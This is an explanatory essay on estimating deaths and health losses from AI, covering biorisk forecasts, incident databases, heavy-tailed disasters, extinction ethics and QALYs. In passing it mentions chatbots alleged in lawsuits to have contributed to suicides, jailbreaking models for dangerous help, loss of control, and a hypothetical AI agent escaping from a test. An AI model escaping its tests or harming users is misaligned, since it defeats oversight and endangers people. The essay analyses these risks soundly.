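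AI models now score near the top on some tests of biological knowledge, but practical obstacles may still keep an attacker's chance of success low. Anterola and colleagues found no test that is hard enough for current models, accepted by several organisations and relevant to an attack as a whole. The experiments closest to such a test have produced conflicting results. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without AI. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 nearly doubled participants' scores, but the company judged the next version slightly less helpful. Those trials were small, and Anthropic reported no margins of error.

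### Forecasts of an epidemic

Other estimates come from asking people to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, including one caused by accident.

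The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median was 1.25 per cent in a scenario where AI had given half of all non-experts the ability to make a flu virus. It dropped to 0.4 per cent with two safeguards added: protection against users who try to trick models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

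The event counts only if it kills 100,000 or more people, so an annual chance of 0.3 per cent means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5 per cent means at least 1,500.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who imagines AI passing the test years early probably also imagines faster progress in other respects. The 1.5 per cent estimate includes the effect of both, so o3's result alone does not show that the risk is 1.5 per cent. When the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, after o3 had passed, the median was again 0.3 per cent, even though the event being forecast now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage.

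*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) directly estimates deaths from epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. The "with AI" column assumes that AI coaches people well in both laboratory work and planning, and that nobody has added safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Brackets show 90 per cent ranges.

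| | Without such AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

If AI also helped identify new dangerous viruses, Righetti's figure would rise to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000.

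Righetti calls these numbers expected deaths, but they appear to be medians. The central estimate for an epidemic's death toll is 2.5 million, and 1 per cent of that is 25,000, not the reported 14,000. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, the mean is about 60,000. Comparing the 14,000 with a mean from another study would then understate the risk about fourfold.

The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they filled in Righetti's model after reading the reasoning behind it. A mistake in the model's structure would affect both sets of figures.

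### A forecast that met an experiment

The later survey is more informative because its forecasters also predicted something that researchers then measured. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the results.

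| Share of novices completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the most about the work. They expected too much from AI in the laboratory, whereas the forecasters in the 2025 study expected AI to achieve high test scores later than it did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, it is hard to say whether experts in general rate the danger too high or too low.

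After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters gave a new estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 whose predictions of the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Individual estimates varied widely, and in the first round the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference.

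The trial offers only limited reassurance. The difference between 6.6 and 5.2 per cent is about five people versus four, and a trial of this size could easily have missed a doubling of the rate. It also tested models that are now well over a year old. The forecasters said their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if a repeat trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

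### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database held more than 1,000 cases in September 2025, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). They include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring systems, leaks of personal data and near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records, including an OECD monitor, to conclude that AI risks are becoming "recurring real-world harms". A list of cases is good evidence for that conclusion but much poorer evidence of how much harm AI does in a year, because one entry may stand for one injured driver or for a whole population. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Dutch system that wrongly identified thousands of families as having committed childcare benefit fraud, a case that counts as only one incident.

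Severity ratings, such as those in the MIT tracker, are meant to correct for this, but Vei and colleagues think precise scores are often arbitrary and prefer to rank harms. They took incidents from another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and measured how concentrated the harm in each category was, using a variant of the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the order of the categories changed little when the team altered the severity rankings or added errors to the data.

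That result may help a regulator decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because a category with few victims can be highly concentrated. Counting deaths requires going back to the individual cases and deciding which deaths to include.

### When a death counts as caused by AI

Deciding whether AI caused a death is hardest for chatbots. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Lawsuits contain families' allegations, so counting them does not show how many deaths chatbots caused.

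Any total of deaths linked to chatbots depends on how close a link is required. The loosest test is whether the person had been using a chatbot. A stricter test is whether its replies plausibly contributed, which someone can judge from the conversation. The strictest test, which an estimate of uplift needs, is whether the person would otherwise have lived. Investigators can rarely settle this from a single case, because many people who die by suicide were already ill or in distress. A fatal overdose through the medication app would be easier to assess, because investigators could compare the dose in the chat log with the dose the patient took.

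Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. That is 10,000 deaths a year, all of which would pass the loosest test even though the chatbot caused none of them. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1 per cent, it would cause 100 more. Chance alone moves a total of 10,000 up or down by about 100 in a typical year, so even perfect national records would not reveal the effect. If the chatbot lowered the rate by 1 per cent instead, it would prevent 100 deaths a year, which no database would list.

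Researchers could learn more by comparing chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or by studying what happens when a company changes how its model responds to users in distress. Developers should at least record in their own logs which of the three tests each death meets.

### Missing reports and missing users

Incident databases depend heavily on press coverage, so they miss harm that nobody recognises or publicises. A doctor who treats an overdose may never learn that the patient had asked a chatbot about the dose. Cybercrime gives some idea of how large the gap can be. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, about 3 per cent of the $500 billion estimate. Part of the difference arises because the FBI's complaints come mostly from the United States, while the larger figure is global and includes spending on defence. But Lukosiute and colleagues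 also describe under-reporting as pervasive.

Publicity can also bias the record upward. After one widely reported death, journalists look for similar ones, so the number of entries may rise even if the danger stays the same.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without usage figures. Ten serious incidents would be alarming for a model with 10,000 users but very few for one with a billion. Developers know how many people use their models and for what, but outsiders seldom do, especially when the weights are public and anyone can run a copy. A rising incident count may therefore mean that AI has become more dangerous, or only that more people use it.

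### Where records can test an estimate

Records are most useful for harm that is frequent and easy to recognise. In the earlier example, the medication app gave 1,000 wrong answers a year, 50 patients acted on them, and the expected number of deaths was 0.5. The developer can check the number of wrong answers within weeks by having pharmacists review a sample of answers, and can check how many patients acted on them by following up with patients. Counting deaths is a cruder check. If the estimate is right, the chance of a year without deaths is 61 per cent. If the true figure were five deaths a year, the chance would be under 1 per cent, so a year with no recorded deaths would be strong evidence against that figure, provided that someone would have noticed the deaths. But it would hardly help to distinguish 0.5 expected deaths from 0.05.

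The total damage from cybercrime is too uncertain to test the estimates against. An extra $67.9 billion would raise the total by about 14 per cent, but the total itself may be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect an AI-driven increase directly in the damage figures. They suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the number of people employed by fraud operations. These signs would show whether criminals are using AI in the ways a risk model assumes, but not how much that use costs victims.

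Only some parts of an epidemic estimate can be tested. The Active Site trial measured one of them, the effect of AI on laboratory skill, and the forecasters had predicted it incorrectly. No trial can measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic or how many would die in one.

### Why a clean record says little about rare disasters

No AI-enabled epidemic has killed 100,000 people in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but this is almost no evidence that the forecasts are too high. If the true chance were 1.5 per cent a year, the probability of four years without such an epidemic would still be 94 per cent. If it were 0.3 per cent, the probability would be 99 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, four years without one rule out only an annual risk above about 53 per cent. Ruling out 1.5 per cent would take about 200 years without one.

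Even that calculation gives the record too much weight, because it treats the four years as alike. The models of 2022 could do far less than today's, so the absence of a disaster then is weak evidence about current models. Failed attempts and near misses are more useful evidence, because there are more of them and they show how far someone got.

Past incidents may also be too small to serve as a guide. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage. It would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, which is ten thousand times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has yet caused. Trends in past incidents can't show how likely such an attack is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control over AI.

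## When one rare disaster dominates the average

Suppose one product kills ten people in accidents every year. Another has never hurt anyone, but each year it has a 1.25-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Both cause ten expected deaths a year, because 0.00000000125 × 8,000,000,000 = 10. Over a decade, the first product will kill a hundred people and the second will almost certainly kill nobody. An average is a poor guide to a disaster that will probably never happen and can happen only once, but it works well for frequent harms, because the real number of deaths over a few years will be close to the estimate.

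If extinction has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, it accounts for 8 million expected deaths a year. When the developer from the earlier examples adds the 0.5 deaths from its medication app and the 38.4 from attacks, the total is 8,000,038.9. Preventing every overdose and every attack would hardly change that total. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader complaint that attention to speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

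### Heavy tails

Losses have a heavy tail if a few extreme events account for much of the total. Deaths from ladder falls do not have a heavy tail, because no single fall can kill many people. The average of past years is therefore a good guide to next year.

With a heavy tail, the average of past events is usually lower than the true average. Imagine a kind of accident that kills ten people in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a million people in the remaining case. The true average is about 1,010 deaths per accident. A historian with records of 100 accidents has a 90 per cent chance of finding no large one, and would then calculate an average of ten, about a hundredth of the true figure. If the records do include a large accident, the average comes out at 10,000 or more, about ten times too high. These errors would balance out over many possible histories, but we have only one, and it probably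 contains no large accident.

Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law. Above some minimum size L, the probability that an event kills more than x people is (L/x)^α. A smaller exponent α makes very deadly events more likely. If α is 1, events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the previous one, and the average is infinite unless deaths have an upper limit.

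Suppose α is 0.5, the smallest event kills 1,000 people and no event can kill more than 8 billion. The median event then kills about 4,000 people, but the mean is about 2.8 million. Nine-tenths of that mean comes from events that kill more than 80 million people, which are roughly one in 300.

### The evidence from wars and epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied this kind of analysis to 2,000 years of wars. A pure power law would allow a war to kill more people than exist, so they capped deaths at the world population, H. They converted each death toll y into a number z that has no upper limit:

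z = L − H × ln((H − y) ÷ (H − L))

They then fitted a heavy tail to the converted numbers and translated the result back into deaths. If H is 8 billion and L is small, the conversion barely changes a death toll of 80 million (to 80.4 million) but raises one of 7.9 billion to 35 billion. The true mean turned out to be considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars, probably at least three times as large according to Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

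Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the gaps between large wars, which they see as evidence against the popular claim that violence has been declining. But in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård studied wars between states since 1816 and found evidence that these wars became less deadly at some point after the Second World War. If so, an average over many centuries may overstate the present danger, even after the correction for missing disasters.

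Cirillo and Taleb made a stronger claim about epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They argued that the distribution of deaths has such a heavy tail that even its mean may be infinite, so decision-makers should not manage the risk by expected averages. Their data covered 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. A reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), reanalyses the same data and finds that a power law may fit, but a log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail and a finite mean, could fit equally well. A longer reply, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), adds that the record omits ten epidemics in Spain alone between 1283 and 1800. It also concedes that log-normal risks can be enormous and that the power law is arguably the more cautious choice.

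About 2,500 years of epidemics are not enough to settle the shape of the tail, and AI disasters have no record at all, so a developer has to assume a shape. A heavy tail is the safer assumption, because a fault that reaches every user of a model in the same week is more like an epidemic than a series of falls from ladders. The developer can calculate the expected deaths with a heavy tail and with a thin one and report both, along with the share that comes from events larger than any in history.

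### Drawing an exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows how often events kill at least N people, so it keeps the information about size that an average loses. Engineers call it an F-N curve, for frequency and number. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Risk Curve* builds one for a system with two possible accidents. One has a 1 in 100 chance per year and kills 10 people, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and kills 100.

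1. List each accident with its deaths and its yearly probability.
2. For each N, pick out the accidents that kill at least N people.
3. Add up their probabilities.
4. Plot the sums against N, usually on logarithmic axes.

| Deaths (N) | Accidents that kill at least N | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Both | 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 |
| 11 to 100 | Only the larger | 0.001 |
| 101 or more | Neither | 0 |

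The area under the curve is the number of expected deaths. Here it is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, the same as 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001. As London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* points out, logarithmic axes make this area hard to judge by eye, so it is best to print the total beside the graph.

The next table does the same for three risks that each cause ten expected deaths a year. The numbers are events per year.

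| | At least 1 death | At least 1,000 | At least 1 million | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten accidents a year that each kill one person | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A disaster that kills 1,000 people once a century | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.25-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction | 0.00000000125 | 0.00000000125 | 0.00000000125 | 0.00000000125 |

Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* compares several American curves, most of which are based on real accidents. The curve for nuclear power is based on calculations, because no nuclear accident in the United States has killed 100 people. For AI, the right-hand end of the curve will always be based on calculation or opinion. A developer can draw that part as a dashed line, with a band showing the range of estimates, so that it doesn't look more certain than it is.

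### One disaster or a thousand accidents

If the curves for two products cross, one product has more small accidents and the other has more large ones. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether one event with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 events with one death each.

People who think one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths often replace the number of deaths, N, with N raised to a power above 1. The disaster then counts as about 4,000 separate deaths with a power of 1.2, and as a million with a power of 2.

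A large event has effects that scattered deaths lack. It can fill every hospital in a region, so people die who would have survived a smaller accident. It can also leave a town without the people who ran it. London Reconnections also describes clustered deaths as more socially sensitive than the same number spread over many small accidents.

But each victim loses just as much whether they die alone or with many others, and giving large events extra weight leads to more deaths. With a power of 1.2, a government would rather prevent one disaster that kills 1,000 people than 3,900 separate deaths, so 2,900 more people would die. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney found that aversion to large disasters can also conflict with fairness. Suppose two people on an island must choose between a hazard that will certainly kill one of them, whose name they know, and a hazard with a 50 per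 cent chance of killing both. Each option has one expected death. Sharing the risk equally means accepting the hazard that may kill both, while aversion to large disasters means sacrificing the named person. The islanders could avoid the conflict if they could draw lots for a single victim.

The public may not want the extra weight either. Treich and Rheinberger (2016), in *Catastrophe aversion*, reviewed studies that asked people to choose between one large accident and many small ones with the same total deaths, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

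*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* rejects every formula based on the number of deaths, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time but changed the American nuclear industry. Similarly, an AI agent that escapes from a test and injures no one may be more important than a bus crash. This is a good reason to leave the death count unweighted and estimate the later consequences separately. A regulator that still wants to be stricter about large accidents can set stricter limits for them, which TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains is the effect of a steep limit line on an F-N diagram.

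### Extinction and the people who would never be born

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, but philosophers disagree about whether those deaths are the whole loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.92 billion people and the second about 8 billion. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

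Nick Bostrom estimated the number of those descendants in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lives for a century, there could be 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. If those lives count, the expected loss from a 1.25-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction is 12.5 million lives a year instead of ten.

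Jan Narveson took the opposite position in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), arguing that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. On this view, failing to exist harms nobody, so extinction is bad only for people alive when it happens. The view fits the common belief that couples do nothing wrong by having no children. But most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, and Narveson's supporters have to explain why misery counts against creating a life if happiness doesn't count in favour. Those who count future lives face what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If every extra life worth living adds value, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes.

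People who count future lives can also reject Bostrom's total. David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who believe extinction is likely should expect a short future. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each century, it will last about ten more centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 100 billion future people, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's total. Bostrom's figure is plausible only if the risk of extinction soon falls and stays low.

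Some authors leave future people out for political reasons. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if it counts only the present generation. They think a democratic government should not make its citizens pay much more than this analysis justifies for the sake of the distant future.

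A developer that adds lives that never begin to its expected deaths is mixing two units, because those lives are not deaths. It can avoid taking a side on how much future generations count by reporting the chance of extinction on a separate line, together with the 8 billion deaths. Readers can then add whatever value they place on those generations, and the deaths from overdoses and attacks stay visible in their own total.

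### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Someone may agree about the value of the future but still refuse to multiply it by a tiny probability. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him many times over. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet, and Pascal hands it over. Anyone who multiplies value by probability without limit can be persuaded in the same way by a sufficiently extreme story, however unlikely it is.

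Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). But small risks add up. If a thousand model releases each carry a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, a developer that ignores anything below one in a million can ignore them all, although their combined risk is about one in a million. Hayden Wilkinson defends multiplying even tiny probabilities by the value at stake in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly by showing that people who refuse to do so may have to change their decisions drastically over tiny differences in probability. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas find serious problems with every position in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), so a developer should not expect to find an uncontroversial rule in philosophy.

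A more practical reason to distrust such numbers is that the reasoning behind a very low estimate may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument for the 1.25-in-a-billion figure is flawed, and that the true risk would then be one in a million. The possible flaw adds one in a billion to the risk, which nearly doubles it.

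### How far the forecasts disagree

Forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe far above one in a billion, so a developer can't dismiss their estimates as Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dominates the expected value. The main problem with the estimates is how much they differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by 2030, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. In the rapid scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe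 from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100.

They also gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If that event killed exactly 50 people, that chance would add 31 expected deaths. The 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050 in the slow world adds at least 8 million expected deaths.

Discussion does little to narrow disagreement between forecasters. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, over eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

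Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance on nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of severe harms, their probabilities were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

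This table converts several forecasts into expected deaths, using a population of 8 billion. The calculation for the 2026 panel uses the minimum death toll, 10 per cent of people, while the calculations for the other groups use the maximum, which is everyone.

| Forecasters | Event | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 9.6 million |
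| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 16 million |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 80 million |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | 400 million |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 16.2% | 1.3 billion |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 1.6 billion |

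*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the survey that produced the researchers' figures. The middle 90 per cent of the survey's 1,321 answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, and the choice between median and mean alone changes the expected deaths threefold. "Disempowerment" could also leave most people alive, and a death count would then overstate the deaths and miss much of what the respondents feared.

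Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists three from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and something broader to others.

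The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million. That is 750,000 times lower, so many people evidently have no stable probability in mind.

### Whose forecast to use

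A developer can't yet use forecasters' track records to decide whose estimates to trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, checks a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, using the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk.

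Estimates from AI models agree closely, but that does not make them better evidence. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, with a median of 10 per cent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys of experts. A developer that replaced a human panel with simulated experts would therefore get a narrow range that hides how much human experts disagree.

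For a single model, the spread between forecasts can change which risk a developer should address first. Suppose a developer believes that its model accounts for one-millionth of the total risk from AI. That share is at most 9.6 expected deaths by 2100 on the sceptics' forecast and at most 1,600 on the worried group's. A medication app that causes 0.5 deaths a year would cause 37 over the same period. Judging by expected deaths alone, the sceptics would tell the developer to fix the app first, while the worried group might tell it to start with preventing the catastrophe.

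## Using quality-adjusted life years

A count of expected deaths leaves out everyone who survives an injury or illness. It also treats the deaths of a 20-year-old and a 95-year-old as equal losses. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) deal with both problems by measuring healthy time. Health economists designed them to compare medical treatments. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a 2026 review that found 15 of 19 high-income countries used them in health care decisions.

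### The arithmetic

Every state of health has a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. A person's total quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are the weight of each state they go through multiplied by the number of years they spend in it, added up across all the states.

In an example from POST, a 55-year-old woman with a long-term illness would live three more years without treatment, at a quality-of-life weight of 0.61, which is 1.83 QALYs. With treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, so the treatment gains her 3.02 QALYs. Harm can be calculated the same way, as QALYs lost. If a chatbot persuaded her to refuse the treatment, she would lose 3.02 QALYs.

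### How a health state gets its weight

*Health outcomes in economic evaluation* (Whitehead and Ali, 2010) describes two common ways to find a weight by interview. In a time trade-off, the interviewer offers a choice between ten years with an illness and a shorter life in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good as ten years with the illness, the weight is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. In a standard gamble, the choice is between living with the illness and taking a treatment that either cures the illness or causes death. Someone who would accept up to a 30 per cent risk of death gives the illness a weight of 0.7.

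Interviewing people about every illness would take too long, so most studies use a questionnaire with ready-made weights. The best known is the EQ-5D, in which patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) uses time trade-off interviews with 1,200 UK adults to value 102 of these states and a statistical model to estimate the rest.

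The weights depend on whom researchers interview and how. Whitehead and Ali report that different methods can give different weights for the same person. Patients often get used to an illness and rate it as less bad than the public does. Some patients refuse to give up any lifetime in exchange for better health, which would imply that they are perfectly healthy. *Valuing Non-Fatal Risks* acknowledges that people's preferences often don't fit the QALY model, but argues that the model's fixed structure helps protect against errors in reasoning.

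Weights also go out of date. The previous UK set came from interviews in the 1990s, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, adopted a new one in August 2026. The new set gives more weight to anxiety and depression, which matters for chatbots. But according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, its weights for mild and moderate states are closer together, so a small change in health counts for less. NICE tested the new weights on 39 of its past decisions. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59 per cent for medicines that relieve conditions such as migraine and eczema without lengthening life. The medicines cost the same, so the same relief now counts for about 37 per cent fewer QALYs. An estimate of mild harm from AI could change by as much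 if the assessor switched to the new weights.

### States worse than death

Many people consider some health states worse than being dead, and these states get negative weights. To measure such a weight, the interviewer asks people to value the state when it follows ten healthy years. Suppose someone thinks that ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state are only as good as five healthy years followed by death. The ten bad years cancel out five healthy ones, so the weight is −5/10, or −0.5.

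ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* gives a weight of −0.567 to the worst state on the new UK scale, extreme problems in all five areas. An earlier study for England, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, put the same state at −0.285 and gave negative weights to 5.1 per cent of states, compared with more than a third on the 1990s scale. NICE rejected the English weights because of concerns about the data and the modelling. These differences are so large that the exact value of a negative weight is unreliable.

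Negative weights can also have the perverse effect of making a death count as a benefit in a risk assessment. If an accident left a 30-year-old in the worst state for 50 years, the loss would be greater than if it had killed them, which many people would accept. But if a second accident then killed that person, the calculation would show a gain. Assessors should decide in advance never to count a death as a benefit.

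### How DALYs differ

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure health lost, so a high number is bad. The formula is

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with a condition × its disability weight.

Disability weights reverse the QALY scale, with 0 for full health and 1 for death. Five years with a condition weighted 0.2 make one disability-adjusted life year (DALY). The scale has no values for states worse than death. Disability weights are meant to measure health, whereas QALY weights measure preferences, so participants in disability-weight surveys usually judge which of two imaginary people is healthier.

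*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that ten health experts rated 483 health states for the 1996 DALY weights, while the latest global weights draw on more than 60,000 members of the public. Early DALYs also gave extra weight to the years of young adults and less weight to future years. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main user of DALYs, dropped both practices in its 2010 edition, so older textbooks may describe an outdated method.

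DALYs suit comparisons between countries because they use the same weights in every country. An assessor can use either unit, but should not add QALYs from one source to DALYs from another.

### One death and ten million small losses

Suppose a fault in an AI product kills a 30-year-old who would have lived another 50 years at an average weight of 0.9. The loss is 50 × 0.9 = 45 QALYs. Economists often discount future health, which means counting it for less the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, the loss is

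0.9 × (1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + … + 1/1.03⁵⁰) = 0.9 × 25.7 = about 23 QALYs.

Suppose a chatbot makes ten million users slightly more anxious, so that each user's quality of life falls by 0.01 for a tenth of a year. Each user loses less than nine hours of healthy life, but the total loss is 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10,000 QALYs. Without discounting, this equals the loss from about 222 such deaths.

Adding up quality-adjusted life years can make millions of trivial harms count as much as hundreds of deaths. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that adding harms together assumes one person's harm of a given size matters exactly as much as another's. Even someone who accepts that assumption may doubt that enough trivial harms can be as bad as hundreds of deaths.

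The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

Alastair Norcross, by contrast, argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough headaches can outweigh a death. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people prefer to travel faster, and few of them think this preference is monstrous. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot, where 222 deaths among ten million users give each user a risk of about one in 45,000. If every user would rather run that risk than be anxious for five weeks, it's hard to say that the anxiety is the smaller harm.

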